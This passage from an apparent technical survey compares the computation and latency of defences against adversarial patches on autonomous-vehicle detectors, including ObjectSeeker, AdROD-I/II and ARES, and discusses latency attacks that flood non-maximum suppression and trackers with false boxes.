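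PatchCleanser doesn't locate objects, so it can't replace a defended detector. It could protect a small classifier that reads a sign after the detector has found it. If each run of that classifier took half a millisecond, 36 runs would take 18 milliseconds, and batching could shorten this considerably because one small crop wouldn't use the whole GPU. This would help against a patch that makes the classifier mistake one sign for another, but not against one that hides the sign from the detector.

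### Repeating only part of the network

The two fastest methods in the table need only one run because they use networks with small receptive fields, meaning that each feature inside the network depends on only a small area of the image. A patch can therefore corrupt only a few features, and the defence can limit their influence on the output. But each feature also carries little information, which explains the low accuracy on unattacked images.

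*PatchCURE* (2023) combines this idea with PatchCleanser's double-masking. The early layers have small receptive fields and run once on the whole image. The defence then masks the features they produce, and only the later layers run again for each mask. If the early layers take time $t_1$ and the later ones $t_2$, then $N$ masks take

$$T \approx t_1 + N\,t_2$$

If a network takes 14 milliseconds to run and spends three-quarters of that time in its early layers, running those layers once and the remaining layers for each of 36 masks takes 10.5 + 36 × 3.5, or about 137 milliseconds. Running the whole network 36 times takes 504 milliseconds.

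This saving in computation somewhat reduces certified robustness. A 32-pixel patch seen through 33-pixel receptive fields can affect features across a 64-pixel band, so the masks must cover more of the scene than the patch does. Putting more layers into the part that runs once reduces the computation in each repeat, but those layers must keep their receptive fields small, which limits accuracy. A designer can choose a compromise between a single-run defence and full PatchCleanser, but even the favourable split in this example is too slow for a 100-millisecond deadline.

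*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified patch defences to classifiers that list several objects in one image, and uses PatchCleanser's double-masking as a component. It has the same two settings as PatchCleanser, patch size and number of masks, and therefore the same basic trade-off. Its output is still not enough for braking or steering, because it doesn't include the objects' positions.

### ObjectSeeker and its certificate

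*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) applies masking to object detectors without having to guess the patch's size. It draws $k$ vertical and $k$ horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blacking out a different side each time. A patch on one side of a line disappears when that side is blacked out, whatever the patch's shape. With one more run on the full image, the defence needs $4k + 1$ detector runs, or 121 at the default of 30 lines in each direction.

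Many of these runs find the same object, often only part of it. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked image if more than 60 per cent of the box lies inside a box of the same class from the full image. It then groups the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and replaces each group with one box that encloses it. On an unattacked frame, the first step normally removes the masked-image boxes, so accuracy hardly changes. In tests by Wu and colleagues, mAP fell from 0.562 to 0.557.

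An attacker might try to exploit the discarding step by creating a false box that absorbs the correct one. The certificate allows for this. For a real object with box $b$, it looks for a box $b_m$, found with the patch completely masked, that satisfies

$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b|}{|b|} > T$$

where $|\cdot|$ is area, $b_m \setminus b$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the object, and $\tau$ is the 60 per cent threshold. Any box that absorbs $b_m$ must contain more than a share $\tau$ of it. Even if that includes all of $b_m$ that lies outside the object, the absorbing box still covers more than a share $T$ of the object. The object is certified if the detector finds such a box for every possible position of the patch.

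The main results use $T = 0$, so detecting any part of the object counts. On KITTI, a dataset of driving images, the shares of objects certified against one square patch covering 1 per cent of the image were:

| Position of the patch | ObjectSeeker | DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 82.6% | 24.2% |
| Close to the object | 49.0% | 8.3% |
| On the object | 10.3% | 0.7% |

DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence from the same group, doesn't guarantee the object's class, so the table's figures for DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker don't require the correct class. Requiring it barely lowers ObjectSeeker's figures.

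The bottom row is the most relevant to a patch on a stop sign, and the certificate in that row covers only about one object in ten. This is partly unavoidable, because a patch covering 1 per cent of a 640 × 640 image measures 64 × 64 pixels, enough to hide a distant sign completely. In COCO, a general collection of photographs, 47 per cent of objects are smaller than that. A certificate for smaller patches would presumably cover more objects.

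ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects, so an attacker may still be able to create false ones. The box can also be far too large, even covering the whole image, which might make a car brake but wouldn't help it steer around anything. Xiang and colleagues offer a variant that guarantees at least 50 per cent intersection over union, but only for patches far from the object. It certified 48.3 per cent of objects in VOC, another general photograph collection. Defending against two patches requires combinations of masks. In a small test with two patches of half a per cent each, 5.1 per cent of objects were certified when the patches were on the object.

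ObjectSeeker's proof allows the attacker to set the patch's pixels to any values. Printed colours, lighting and the camera restrict a real attacker, so ObjectSeeker may resist more printed patches than it can certify. Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest the difference isn't large enough to rely on, since their four stop-sign attacks still succeeded 29 to 76 per cent of the time.

### The time ObjectSeeker needs

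Wu and colleagues measured a runtime ratio of 96.6 for ObjectSeeker. With a 14.1-millisecond detector, one frame takes about 1.4 seconds, and a car at 40 km/h travels 15 metres in that time. If they used the default 121 runs, each took about 0.8 times as long as an ordinary run. The masked images contain fewer objects for non-maximum suppression to process, which may explain part of the difference.

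Xiang and colleagues report a much faster 40 milliseconds per frame. They used ten lines in each direction instead of 30, which reduces the runs to 41, shrank the images from 1280 to 640 pixels, and spread the work over eight RTX A4000 workstation GPUs. The fewer lines and smaller images reduced robustness on VOC very little, so both are worth copying. The eight GPUs, which are not available in a car, cut the time for 1280-pixel images from 771 to 117 milliseconds. The total computation stayed the same, though, and one small GPU has to do all of it in sequence. On the Xavier, 41 runs at 0.8 times 14.1 milliseconds would take about 460 milliseconds.

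They also suggest applying the defence to only some frames. Running in the background on a fifth of the Xavier's GPU time, the default version of ObjectSeeker would take about 7 seconds to finish a frame. A car at 40 km/h would travel 76 metres in that time. The result could reveal an attack afterwards, but it would come too late to help the car stop at the sign.

DetectorGuard takes about twice the undefended time, or 28 milliseconds on the Xavier. When runtime is limited to less than about 20 times the undefended time, it certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker, which can then use only a few masks. However, DetectorGuard raises an alarm instead of recovering the missing box, and it raised false alarms on 0.2 per cent of unattacked KITTI images. At 30 frames per second, that would be between three and four false alarms a minute if video frames triggered them at the same rate, which is too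 often for a car to brake each time.

### AdROD-I

Wu and colleagues' ten-detector defence, AdROD-I, needs far fewer runs than defences with proven robustness, but it offers no such proof. An ordinary ensemble combines several fixed networks, so an attacker who obtains them can optimise one patch against them all. AdROD-I generates new detectors from random numbers for every frame, so the attacker can't know exactly which ones will process the patch.

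A hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network, generates the detectors. The standard version generates every weight from scratch. AdROD-I keeps the original detector's weights $\Theta$ and generates only a correction:

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

For a layer with $b \times a$ weights, $B$ has $b \times r$ numbers and $A$ has $r \times a$. Wu and colleagues use $r = 4$, so a layer with 256 × 2,304 weights needs 10,240 generated numbers instead of 589,824.

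This shrinks the hypernetwork for YOLO-small from 635 million parameters to about 10 million, and from 1,270 MB to 20 MB at 16-bit precision. It also reduces memory traffic. A Jetson Orin Nano, with 102 GB/s of bandwidth, takes at least 12 milliseconds to read 1,270 MB. If a standard hypernetwork generated ten detectors separately, reading its parameters alone would take over 120 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the small one.

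A patch can still work on most of the detectors when only their weights differ, so AdROD-I also shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image. The random numbers that determine a detector's weights also set the order of its pixels, with a different order for each colour. Training makes each generated detector work on images shuffled in its own order, while the patch was designed for unshuffled images.

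Wu and colleagues tested the two ideas separately and together, keeping every detection that any of the ten detectors made. The attack hid stop signs 73 per cent of the time from the undefended detector:

| Version | Attack success rate | mAP, unattacked |
|---|---|---|
| Varied weights only | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Shuffled pixels only | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

The combination works far better than either part, but its mAP is a quarter below the undefended detector's 0.562, because the ten detectors produce many false detections and shuffling makes some real objects harder to detect. AdROD-I filters the detections, keeping all those with a confidence of at least 0.5. Below that threshold, it keeps only those at the ten locations where the detectors' objectness scores vary most, because a patch tends to fool some detectors and not others, while ordinary false detections appear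 more consistently. It then merges the result with the original detector's output on the unshuffled image. These steps raise mAP to 0.541 without increasing the attack success rate.

### What AdROD-I costs on the Xavier

The runtime ratio with $K$ generated detectors is $1.148K + 1.63$. For ten detectors and an undefended time of 14.1 milliseconds, it divides as follows:

| Step | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|
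| Generating weights | 1.69 | 24 ms |
| Shuffling pixels | 0.41 | 6 ms |
| Running ten detectors | 9.38 | 132 ms |
| Original detector and merging | 1.63 | 23 ms |
| Total | 13.11 | 185 ms |

Running each generated detector takes slightly more computation than an ordinary run. Ordinary batching can't help much, because it applies one set of weights to many images, and here every image has its own set. Wu and colleagues found that the overhead grew almost linearly with the number of detectors, up to 30.

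Using fewer detectors is the most direct way to save time. Four take about 88 milliseconds, which fits a 100-millisecond deadline for perception, while five take 104 milliseconds. Even two take 55 milliseconds, so AdROD-I can't meet a 33-millisecond deadline on this computer. With YOLO-small, the attack success rate falls as the number of detectors rises, with little further gain beyond ten. The number mattered much less with Faster R-CNN, where two detectors reduced the attack success rate from 63.5 to 9 per cent and four did no better, but mAP fell from 0.252 to about 0.223. Two or three detectors are worth testing on the actual network before using ten.

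A system could also reuse each set of generated weights for several frames, which would save up to 24 milliseconds on most of them. A printed patch can't change between frames, so the attacker would gain little time to respond. But a patch that fools one set would keep fooling it until the weights change, whereas new detectors on every frame make a long run of misses less likely. Wu and colleagues did not test reusing weights. Their on-demand version, AdROD-II, saves more by leaving the ensemble off until a tracked object disappears.

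### Adaptive attacks on AdROD-I

To test AdROD-I against attackers who know about it, Wu and colleagues optimised new stop-sign patches against the original detector and a set of stand-ins for the generated detectors. Shuffling only moves pixels, so the attacker can easily calculate gradients through it. The random numbers were the only thing kept secret from the attacker in every test.

| Available to the attacker | Success with 2 stand-ins | Success with 10 stand-ins |
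|---|---|---|
| Original detector and previously generated weights | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| Original detector and hypernetwork | 25.7% | 15.3% |
| All three | 24.5% | 16.9% |

A patch designed only for the original detector succeeded 19.5 per cent of the time, about 6 percentage points below the best adaptive attack's 25.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues also tried to defeat the selection step by rewarding patches that made the stand-ins' objectness scores agree, but every version of that attack succeeded less than 25.7 per cent of the time. Patches that forced strong agreement also became less effective against the undefended detector.

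These results are encouraging, but a stronger attack may be possible. Ten stand-ins represent the defence better than two, so using ten should help the attacker, yet it lowered the success rate in every row. Wu and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of finding one patch that hides the sign from so many detectors. That may be right, but the two-stand-in patches did better against the full defence, so the search with ten clearly missed more effective patches. More optimisation steps, or starting from the best two-stand-in patch, might raise the success rate. The tests also covered only stop signs, with the patches added to the images digitally.

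AdROD-I did worse in a separate vehicle-security challenge, for which a third party recorded the video from a car travelling at 20 km/h, with a wide-angle camera that made the sign appear smaller. Two versions of the patch succeeded 76 and 72 per cent of the time against the undefended detector, and 31 and 22 per cent against AdROD-I. The patches weren't designed to defeat the defence, yet they succeeded roughly ten times as often as the 2.5 per cent average on the private road. Because the results seem to depend on the conditions, anyone considering AdROD-I should repeat the adaptive attacks with the car's own camera and the number of detectors that its computer can run.

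## Running a costly defence only when a cheap check calls for it

Most cars will never encounter an adversarial patch, so a defence that runs ten detectors on every frame spends almost all its time on ordinary scenes. An on-demand defence avoids most of that work by running only when a check that needs little computation raises an alarm.

### Average cost and worst-case cost

Suppose the undefended detector takes time $t$, the check takes $c$, and the expensive defence takes $D$ and runs on a share $q$ of frames. Then

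$$T_{\text{average}} = t + c + qD, \qquad T_{\text{worst}} = t + c + D$$

Making alarms rarer lowers the average processing time but not the worst case, and each frame has to meet its own deadline. If normal processing takes $t$ = 14 milliseconds per frame, the check adds $c$ = 0.5 milliseconds, and the defence adds $D$ = 170 milliseconds on the one frame in 200 that raises an alarm, the average is 15.4 milliseconds and the worst case is 184.5 milliseconds.

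Even P99 latency can fail to show how slow an on-demand defence becomes during an attack. In the example, only 0.5 per cent of frames are slow in ordinary driving, so P99 latency is still 14.5 milliseconds, but nearly every frame could take 184.5 milliseconds during an attack. P99 latency should therefore be measured separately with the slow part of the defence switched on.

### AdROD-II step by step

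AdROD-II is the on-demand version of Wu and colleagues' ten-detector defence. Its check uses the tracker's Kalman filter. When a tracked object disappears, AdROD-II works as follows:

1. If the object's box had been shrinking, as it would for a car driving away or passing behind something, AdROD-II treats the disappearance as normal. Otherwise it adds the object to a watch set.
2. The Kalman filter goes on predicting where the object should be. If the ordinary detector finds it again, normal tracking resumes.
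3. If the object is still missing on the third frame, AdROD-II generates a new detector, runs it, and keeps only detections that match a watched object's predicted position.
4. It generates and runs more detectors one at a time, up to ten, and stops once it has recovered every watched object in that frame.
5. If it recovers nothing for a sustained period, it issues a warning and switches the generated detectors off.

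In one recording from the private road, the ordinary detector stopped detecting the stop sign at frame 126. AdROD-II checked for the sign during frames 126 and 127 and started the generated detectors on frame 128.

Matching detections to predicted positions also removes most of the false detections that AdROD-I must filter out. But the wait lets a few more attacks through. The attack success rate on the private road was 5.8 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for AdROD-I. In the third-party vehicle challenge, it was about 34 per cent for both versions of the patch.

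### How many detectors fit the deadline

With $k$ generated detectors running, the runtime ratio is $1.21k + 1.03$, so the average of 5.08 under attack corresponds to about 3.3 detectors per frame. The table uses both undefended times for the Xavier:

| Generated detectors | Runtime ratio | Time, 14.1 ms baseline | Time, 14.9 ms baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| 1 | 2.24 | 32 ms | 33 ms |
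| 4 | 5.87 | 83 ms | 87 ms |
| 5 | 7.08 | 100 ms | 105 ms |
| 10 | 13.13 | 185 ms | 196 ms |

A 100-millisecond deadline allows about five detectors, and four is the safer limit.

If every generated detector had the same independent chance of recovering the sign, an average of 3.3 detectors per frame with a maximum of ten would imply a chance of about 29 per cent each. About 18 per cent of frames would then need more than five detectors and miss the deadline. Real failures are probably not independent, because a frame that defeats one detector is likely to defeat others, and late frames may come in runs.

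Setting the maximum to four would solve the timing problem. In the same model, four detectors recover the sign in about three-quarters of frames, and the next frame gets four new ones. Wu and colleagues' results with Faster R-CNN suggest that a limit this low can work, though YOLO-small would need its own test. With Faster R-CNN, a maximum of four cut the attack success rate from 63.5 to 7.1 per cent, and a maximum of two cut it to 13.7 per cent.

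### The three-frame wait

Three frame intervals pass between the last ordinary detection and the first frame on which the generated detectors run. At 20 frames per second, this delay lasts 150 milliseconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres. At 5 frames per second, it lasts 600 milliseconds and the car travels 6.7 metres, which is most of the 7.7 metres it could travel before it had to brake in the earlier example.

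When Wu and colleagues started the defence on the first missed frame, the attack success rate fell to 3.3 per cent, but the ordinary detector often loses real objects for a single frame, and the defence started almost every time. Waiting five frames raised the attack success rate to 7.9 per cent. Setting the wait in milliseconds would keep it from lengthening at low frame rates, but at 5 frames per second a 150-millisecond wait is shorter than one frame, so the false alarms would return.

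The driving simulations show how the wait affects braking. With perception running at 20 frames per second, AdROD-II missed no stops up to 35 km/h and stopped slightly further from the line than AdROD-I, because it follows the sign continuously once active. At 40 km/h it occasionally missed a stop. With perception at 5 to 10 frames per second, missed and late stops at 40 km/h became more common, while AdROD-I still missed none.

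These tests ran both versions at the same frame rate, which favours AdROD-I. On the Xavier, AdROD-I reaches only 5.4 frames per second, while AdROD-II can run at 20 until an alarm is raised. But at 40 km/h, even AdROD-I at 5 frames per second did slightly better than AdROD-II at 20. For this one task, the continuous defence is a little safer, though it occupies the GPU all the time.

### Objects never detected before the attack

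AdROD-II can't react to losing an object that the ordinary detector never found. Suppose a car turns a corner at 20 km/h and a stop sign comes into view 8 metres ahead. On the private road, the patch hid the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres, so no track would exist until the car was 4 metres away. The car needs 3.1 metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared, which leaves 0.16 seconds to detect the sign and react.

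Wu and colleagues suggest running the generated detectors periodically as a fallback. Running all ten once a second would add about 170 milliseconds of work per second on the Xavier, but at 20 km/h the car travels 5.6 metres between checks and could cross the whole 4-metre stretch without a check. Running one generated detector on every frame would spread the work more evenly and take about 32 milliseconds per frame. Either way, AdROD-II would have no predicted position to match, so it would need AdROD-I's filtering of false detections.

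An attacker might also exploit the rule for normal disappearances with a pattern that makes the box shrink gradually before the object vanishes. Wu and colleagues' adaptive attacks targeted the generated detectors, not this rule. A team should therefore test attacks on both the check and the defence it triggers.

### ARES and mixed-criticality scheduling

Designers of real-time systems have long had to plan for rare cases in which a task runs unusually long. In a mixed-criticality system, tasks of different importance share a processor, and each critical task has two estimates of its longest running time, one everyday and one more cautious. *Combining Task-level and System-level Scheduling Modes for Mixed Criticality Systems* (2020) describes a scheme in which a critical task that overruns its everyday estimate switches to a high-criticality mode. When the system as a whole is in its critical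 mode, less important tasks keep running, but less often.

*ARES* (Park, Baek and Lee, 2025) applies this idea to adversarial patches. The car normally runs a fast detector with little protection. When the system detects an attack, it switches to a slow, certifiably robust detector, and a transition manager handles the tasks running at the time of the switch. An accompanying analysis establishes in advance whether all tasks can meet their deadlines, which can't be determined from AdROD-II's average frame rate.

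Suppose the computer repeats its work every 100 milliseconds, with 15 for the detector and 60 for less important tasks. If an alarm adds 68 milliseconds of detection, the less important tasks have only 17 left and can do about a quarter of their usual work. If they have already started when the alarm comes and must finish, that cycle takes 143 milliseconds, which is longer than the 100 available. *Improving Mixed-Criticality System Consistency and Behavior on Multiprocessor Platforms* (2013) warns of this kind of temporary overload and says it must not delay the critical tasks. Because NVIDIA's driving software uses a fixed schedule, a team would probably have to prepare a second schedule and a safe point for switching to it.

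*ARES* reports up to 8.9 times the frame rate of its baseline. On randomly generated sets of tasks, schedulability improved by 40.8 to 62.9 per cent. The gain in frame rate depends heavily on how often the system is under attack. If the robust detector has a runtime ratio $R$ and runs on a share $q$ of frames, switching is faster than running it all the time by a factor of

$$\frac{R}{1 + q(R - 1)}$$

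With ObjectSeeker's ratio of 96.6, selective use reduces computation by a factor of about 49 if one frame in a hundred needs the robust detector and 9 if one in ten does. If every frame needs it, as in a continuous attack, there is no saving. A detector that takes 1.4 seconds on the Xavier also misses a 100-millisecond deadline whenever it runs, however rarely that is.

Switching also weakens the certificate. The proof applies only to frames that the robust detector processes, and an attacker who evades the check faces the ordinary detector. The whole system would be certified only if the check were proven never to miss an attack within the stated limits.

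### Comparing the detector's output across frames

AdROD-II's check takes about 0.4 milliseconds on the Xavier, or 3% of the time of one detector run, because a tracker has already done most of the computation. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Mu, 2024) proposes ADAV, which compares frames without a tracker. It calculates the mean squared difference between YOLO's output for the current frame and its output for the frame half a second earlier. The difference averaged 25.5 between two clean frames and 46.9 when a patch had come into view.

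When the difference is too large, ADAV calculates which pixels contributed most to it. It then blanks out small areas where the total contribution is unusually high and runs the detector again. An alarm therefore adds one backward pass and one more detector run. This amount of work is nearly fixed, so it is easier to schedule than AdROD-II's one to ten detectors. The backward pass also needs extra memory while it runs.

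On an NVIDIA T4, a data-centre GPU, the detector ran at 63 frames per second without a defence. With ADAV, it ran at 56 frames per second on clean video and 20 under attack. ADAV raised mean average precision from 0.22 to 0.36 under attack and lowered it from 0.46 to 0.44 on clean video.

ADAV flagged 95 per cent of frames with large patches but only 52 per cent of those with smaller ones. For large patches, 83 per cent of its alarms were correct. If half the test frames were clean, which fits the reported accuracy of 88 per cent, ADAV raised a false alarm on about one clean frame in five. The frame rate on clean frames suggests a false alarm rate of 6 per cent at most, so the two measurements may cover different mixes of frames. False alarms harm speed more than accuracy, because ADAV may find no unusual areas to blank out.

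The larger weakness is that ADAV relies on a clean reference frame. Mu assumes that the first half second of video is clean or that another defence has cleaned it. ADAV then stores each output that raises no alarm as a clean reference. If it misses a patch, it will compare a later attacked frame with an attacked reference, find them similar, and probably miss the patch again. The experiments did not include an attacker who tried to exploit this.

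### Comparing the camera with lidar

A printed patch changes an object's colours but hardly affects its shape, so lidar should still detect a car or person that the camera misses. If the car already runs a lidar detector, comparing its list of objects with the camera's takes very little time. Adding a lidar detector to a car that doesn't have one requires much more computation. The comparison also has to wait for the slower sensor, and the stereo-camera and lidar defence that Shen and colleagues reviewed couldn't keep up with its sensors. The comparison is less useful for signs and traffic lights, since lidar can find a flat plate by the road but can't reliably tell what is printed on it.

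*Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against attackers who place objects near a vehicle to hide it from a lidar detector. The defence uses a generative model to predict the vehicle's surface directly, then removes nearby points that appear to come from the attacker's objects. It runs before detection, uses only the lidar data, and works without information about the number or shape of the objects.

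This could make lidar a more trustworthy reference for checking the camera, but it is a separate defence and also takes time. Zhang and colleagues report minimal latency, measured as the average time per attacked frame. A team would still need to know the time for the slowest frame and the combined time when the camera and lidar networks share one GPU.

### Sharing work with the main network

Some checks try to detect an attack from how the network responds to the image. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, such as by reducing the number of colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and raises an alarm if the network's output changes too much. Deng and colleagues tested it on their steering networks. A sensitive threshold caught nearly all the attacks but raised false alarms on 40 per cent of clean images. A looser threshold caught 78 per cent of attacks, with false alarms on 5 per cent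 of clean images.

Feature squeezing adds a lot of computation because the network has to run again on each simplified image. With two simplified versions of every frame, YOLO-small would need about 42 milliseconds per frame on the Xavier instead of 14, before any defence runs.

Chen and Ray, in *GERALT*, reduce this computing load by having the check and the main network share work. A small network, SqueezeNet, looks for attacks, and the main classifier, AlexNet, uses SqueezeNet's intermediate features instead of running its own early layers. Where the two connect strongly affects accuracy. On 43 classes of traffic sign, the best connection gave 94.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.6 for AlexNet alone, but only resizing the features to fit gave at most 76.6 per cent. The combined system detected 94.8 per cent of attacks and ran about three times as fast on a programmable chip designed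 for it.

A Jetson would not get all of that speed-up, since some of it comes from the custom hardware. The attacks were small changes across the whole image, made to fool a classifier. A team using a detector would have to retrain the shared network and repeat its accuracy tests. A patch that corrupts the shared features could also affect the check and the detector at the same time.

Another approach checks whether the values inside the network look normal. Joo, Kim and Kim (2022), in *Software-based Adversarial Attack Detection System for Embedded Systems*, ran such a method on a Jetson AGX Xavier. For each hidden layer, one model learns which values ordinary images produce, and another learns how consecutive layers normally relate. The checks run in parallel with the main network but finish after it, so the car has to wait for them or use a result that may be wrong.

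Checking every layer of MobileNet, a small image classifier, took more than 18 GB of memory. Joo and colleagues kept only the layers that were best at detecting attacks, which cut memory use by 83.9 per cent, to roughly 3 GB. That is still more than a third of the memory on an 8 GB Orin Nano. They also moved the work from separate processes to threads within one process, and the delay between the network's output and the detection result fell by 96.7 to 99.6 per cent. They chose the layers using 100 images altered by a simple one-step attack, and other layers may be better at detecting a patch.

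### Hardware counters

A computer already records its GPU load, memory use and power, so detecting an attack that left a trace in these figures would take almost no extra computation. Deng and colleagues looked for such traces in 2020, assuming that malware in the car was computing a new attack for each image. On a desktop GPU, the two attacks that repeatedly calculate gradients added 42 to 244 milliseconds to each prediction and raised GPU use by 17 to 36 per cent. Two attacks that applied a ready-made pattern changed prediction time by less than 0.2 milliseconds.

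The check therefore detects the computation used to create an attack. The maker of a printed patch does that computation beforehand on another computer, so the load on the car's computer should not rise.

Bouhlal and Brust tested whether processing an altered image leaves a trace even when the image was prepared in advance. On a Jetson AGX Orin with satellite images of ships, they found the hardware readings noisy and largely uninformative. This is to be expected, because a network normally performs the same multiplications whatever the image contains. Their detection system relied mainly on features of the image, and to a lesser extent on measurements of the network's behaviour.

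Earlier results that Bouhlal and Brust review are mixed. One study detected up to 99.25 per cent of attacks from cache misses, while another found differences of only about 1 per cent in processor counters, with no consistent pattern. GPU readings gave 80 to 90 per cent accuracy for some attacks on handwritten digits but 65 to 70 per cent on more varied images. Counters may work for a particular chip and network, but the Jetson result, which comes from the hardware most like a car's computer, gives little reason to rely on them against patches. Counters remain useful for detecting malware, and perhaps latency attacks, which do change the amount of work.

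### The cost of false alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks low in a paper can be high in a car that processes 30 frames a second. The table assumes that each false alarm starts all ten of AdROD-II's generated detectors for one frame:

| Clean frames that raise an alarm | False alarms per minute | Average runtime ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 18 | 1.15 |
| 5% | 90 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 360 | 3.45 |
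| 40% | 720 | 5.87 |

Feature squeezing's looser threshold corresponds to the 5 per cent row. Even at 0.1 per cent, where the average ratio barely changes, almost two frames a minute would take 185 milliseconds each.

Some false alarms take AdROD-II more computation than real attacks do. When the ordinary detector briefly reports an object that isn't there and then loses it, the generated detectors have no real object to find, so all ten run on every frame until AdROD-II stops searching. A real sign needs only 3.3 of them on average. Teams should therefore record how long false alarms last as well as how often they occur, over many hours of ordinary driving that includes rain, glare and heavy traffic.

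### Setting off the expensive mode on purpose

An attacker can use the same weakness to slow the car's object detection without defeating the generated detectors. A projector could show a sign for half a second and then switch off, or a printed pattern could create a false object that disappears as the car approaches. AdROD-II would search for the missing object with all ten detectors, and the Xavier's frame rate could fall from 68.7 to 5.4 frames per second. One object that it can't recover is enough to cause this, because AdROD-II stops early only after recovering everything in the watch set.

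Limiting the number of detectors run per frame is the most reliable protection, because it bounds the delay whatever the cause of the alarm. Limiting how often the defence may start is riskier, because an attacker could use up the permitted starts with a decoy and place the real patch just beyond it. A team could also run the generated detectors in the background alongside the ordinary detector, but the two would compete for the GPU and the recovered objects would be reported late.

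The car can also respond to an alarm by slowing down, which needs almost no computing. In the earlier braking example, slowing from 40 to 20 km/h raises the time available before braking from 0.69 to 3.0 seconds, enough for 16 frames at 185 milliseconds each. Attackers could then make cars slow down by triggering false alarms. This is usually less dangerous than a missed stop sign, but not on a fast road with traffic close behind.

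## Attacks that overload the driving computer and the defences that cap its work

A latency attack is meant to slow the system down rather than make its output wrong. One kind uses a decoy to switch on a compute-heavy defence. Others work even on a car with no defence, by altering the image so that the detector reports many objects that aren't there. The later steps then have far more boxes to process than in an ordinary scene.

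### Steps whose running time depends on the scene

The detector's network does the same arithmetic on every frame, so false objects hardly affect its running time. Non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate boxes, compares boxes in pairs, so twice as many boxes need about four times as many comparisons. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Can’t Slow Me Down* (2025), model its running time for $n$ candidate boxes as

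$$T_{\text{NMS}} = \begin{cases} T_{\text{base}} & n \le n_0 \\ a\,n^2 & n > n_0 \end{cases}$$

where $n_0$ is the number of boxes the computer can process with no noticeable delay, and $a$ depends on the hardware. On Jetson boards, the comparisons themselves took most of the extra time. On desktop GPUs, copying data between the GPU and CPU took most of it, so a larger GPU reduces the problem without removing it.

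The tracker compares each of its $M$ tracks with each of the $N$ new detections, which gives $M \times N$ scores. Twenty tracks and 20 detections need 400 scores, while 1,000 tracks and 500 detections need 500,000. The tracker then looks for the best overall matching, and with some algorithms the time this takes can grow with the cube of the larger of $M$ and $N$.

### How a defence reduces the margin

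Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, added a faint pattern to driving video and timed the detector and tracker on a Jetson AGX Orin. With the YOLOv10-n detector and the OC-SORT tracker, the attack raised P99 latency from about 12 to 26 milliseconds, still within a 33-millisecond deadline. If the car also ran a patch defence that added a constant 10 milliseconds, P99 latency on ordinary video would be about 22 milliseconds. The same attack would then raise it to about 36 milliseconds, past the deadline, because the defence would have used some of the spare time that had absorbed the attack.

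Wang and colleagues' model shows how quickly the margin shrinks. If the deadline is $D$, the rest of the pipeline takes $T_0$ and the defence takes $T_d$, the largest number of boxes that NMS can process in time is about

$$n_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{D - T_0 - T_d}{a}}$$

On the Xavier, undefended YOLO-small finishes 86 milliseconds before a 100-millisecond deadline. AdROD-I with four generated detectors finishes only 12 milliseconds before it, so an attacker needs about 37 per cent as many false boxes to make the frame late as with the undefended detector. If the defence runs NMS separately after each of its five detector runs, the figure falls to about 17 per cent, although the varied detectors might also produce fewer false boxes.

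### Detectors that need no duplicate removal

Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, learn to give one box per object and don't need NMS. In the TrackFlood tests, attacks changed their running time by no more than 1 per cent, but the extra boxes slowed the tracker.

The slowdown depended on the strength of the pattern. When it changed each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, pipelines with the tracker ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and met every 33-millisecond deadline. At 32 levels, which Gu and colleagues treat as a stress test, YOLOv10 took 6.9 times as long with ByteTrack and missed 62 per cent of deadlines. With OC-SORT it took 13.5 times as long and missed them all. The attacker in these tests could change pixels between the camera and the detector, which is much harder than putting up a poster.

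A low slowdown ratio can hide missed deadlines. BoT-SORT, another tracker, has a step that corrects for camera movement and takes 12 to 21 milliseconds whatever the number of boxes. The same false detections made the tracker take 3.08 times as long without that step and 1.23 times as long with it. The lower ratio doesn't make the version with the step safer, because that version takes longer in total and missed some deadlines even under the weakest attack.

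One simple defence passes only the most confident detections to the tracker. For RT-DETR, which produces about 23 detections per frame on clean video, a limit of ten cut the slowdown from 8 to 1 per cent but discarded 58 per cent of the clean detections. A limit of 40 kept 97 per cent of them but hardly reduced the slowdown. Neither limit is a good trade-off against such a mild attack, though a limit would be more useful against a strong one. The tests counted detections without checking which were correct, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

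### Why a limit on detections does not limit tracks

A limit reduces work only in the steps that come after it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the widely used Ultralytics YOLO software, which by default returns at most 300 detections per frame. The software applies this limit after non-maximum suppression (NMS), so the limit reduces the tracker's work on that frame but does not shorten NMS.

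The tracker also keeps tracks from earlier frames. When an object disappears, the tracker holds its track for a while in case the object has only passed behind something. If it holds lost tracks for $R$ frames and receives up to $D_{\max}$ detections in each, false objects can build up to roughly

$$M \approx R \times D_{\max}$$

tracks. With 30 frames and 500 detections, that is 15,000. Even a limit of 50 detections allows about 1,500. Lowering the limit further would start to discard real objects in crowded scenes, which is Wang and colleagues' main objection to fixed limits.

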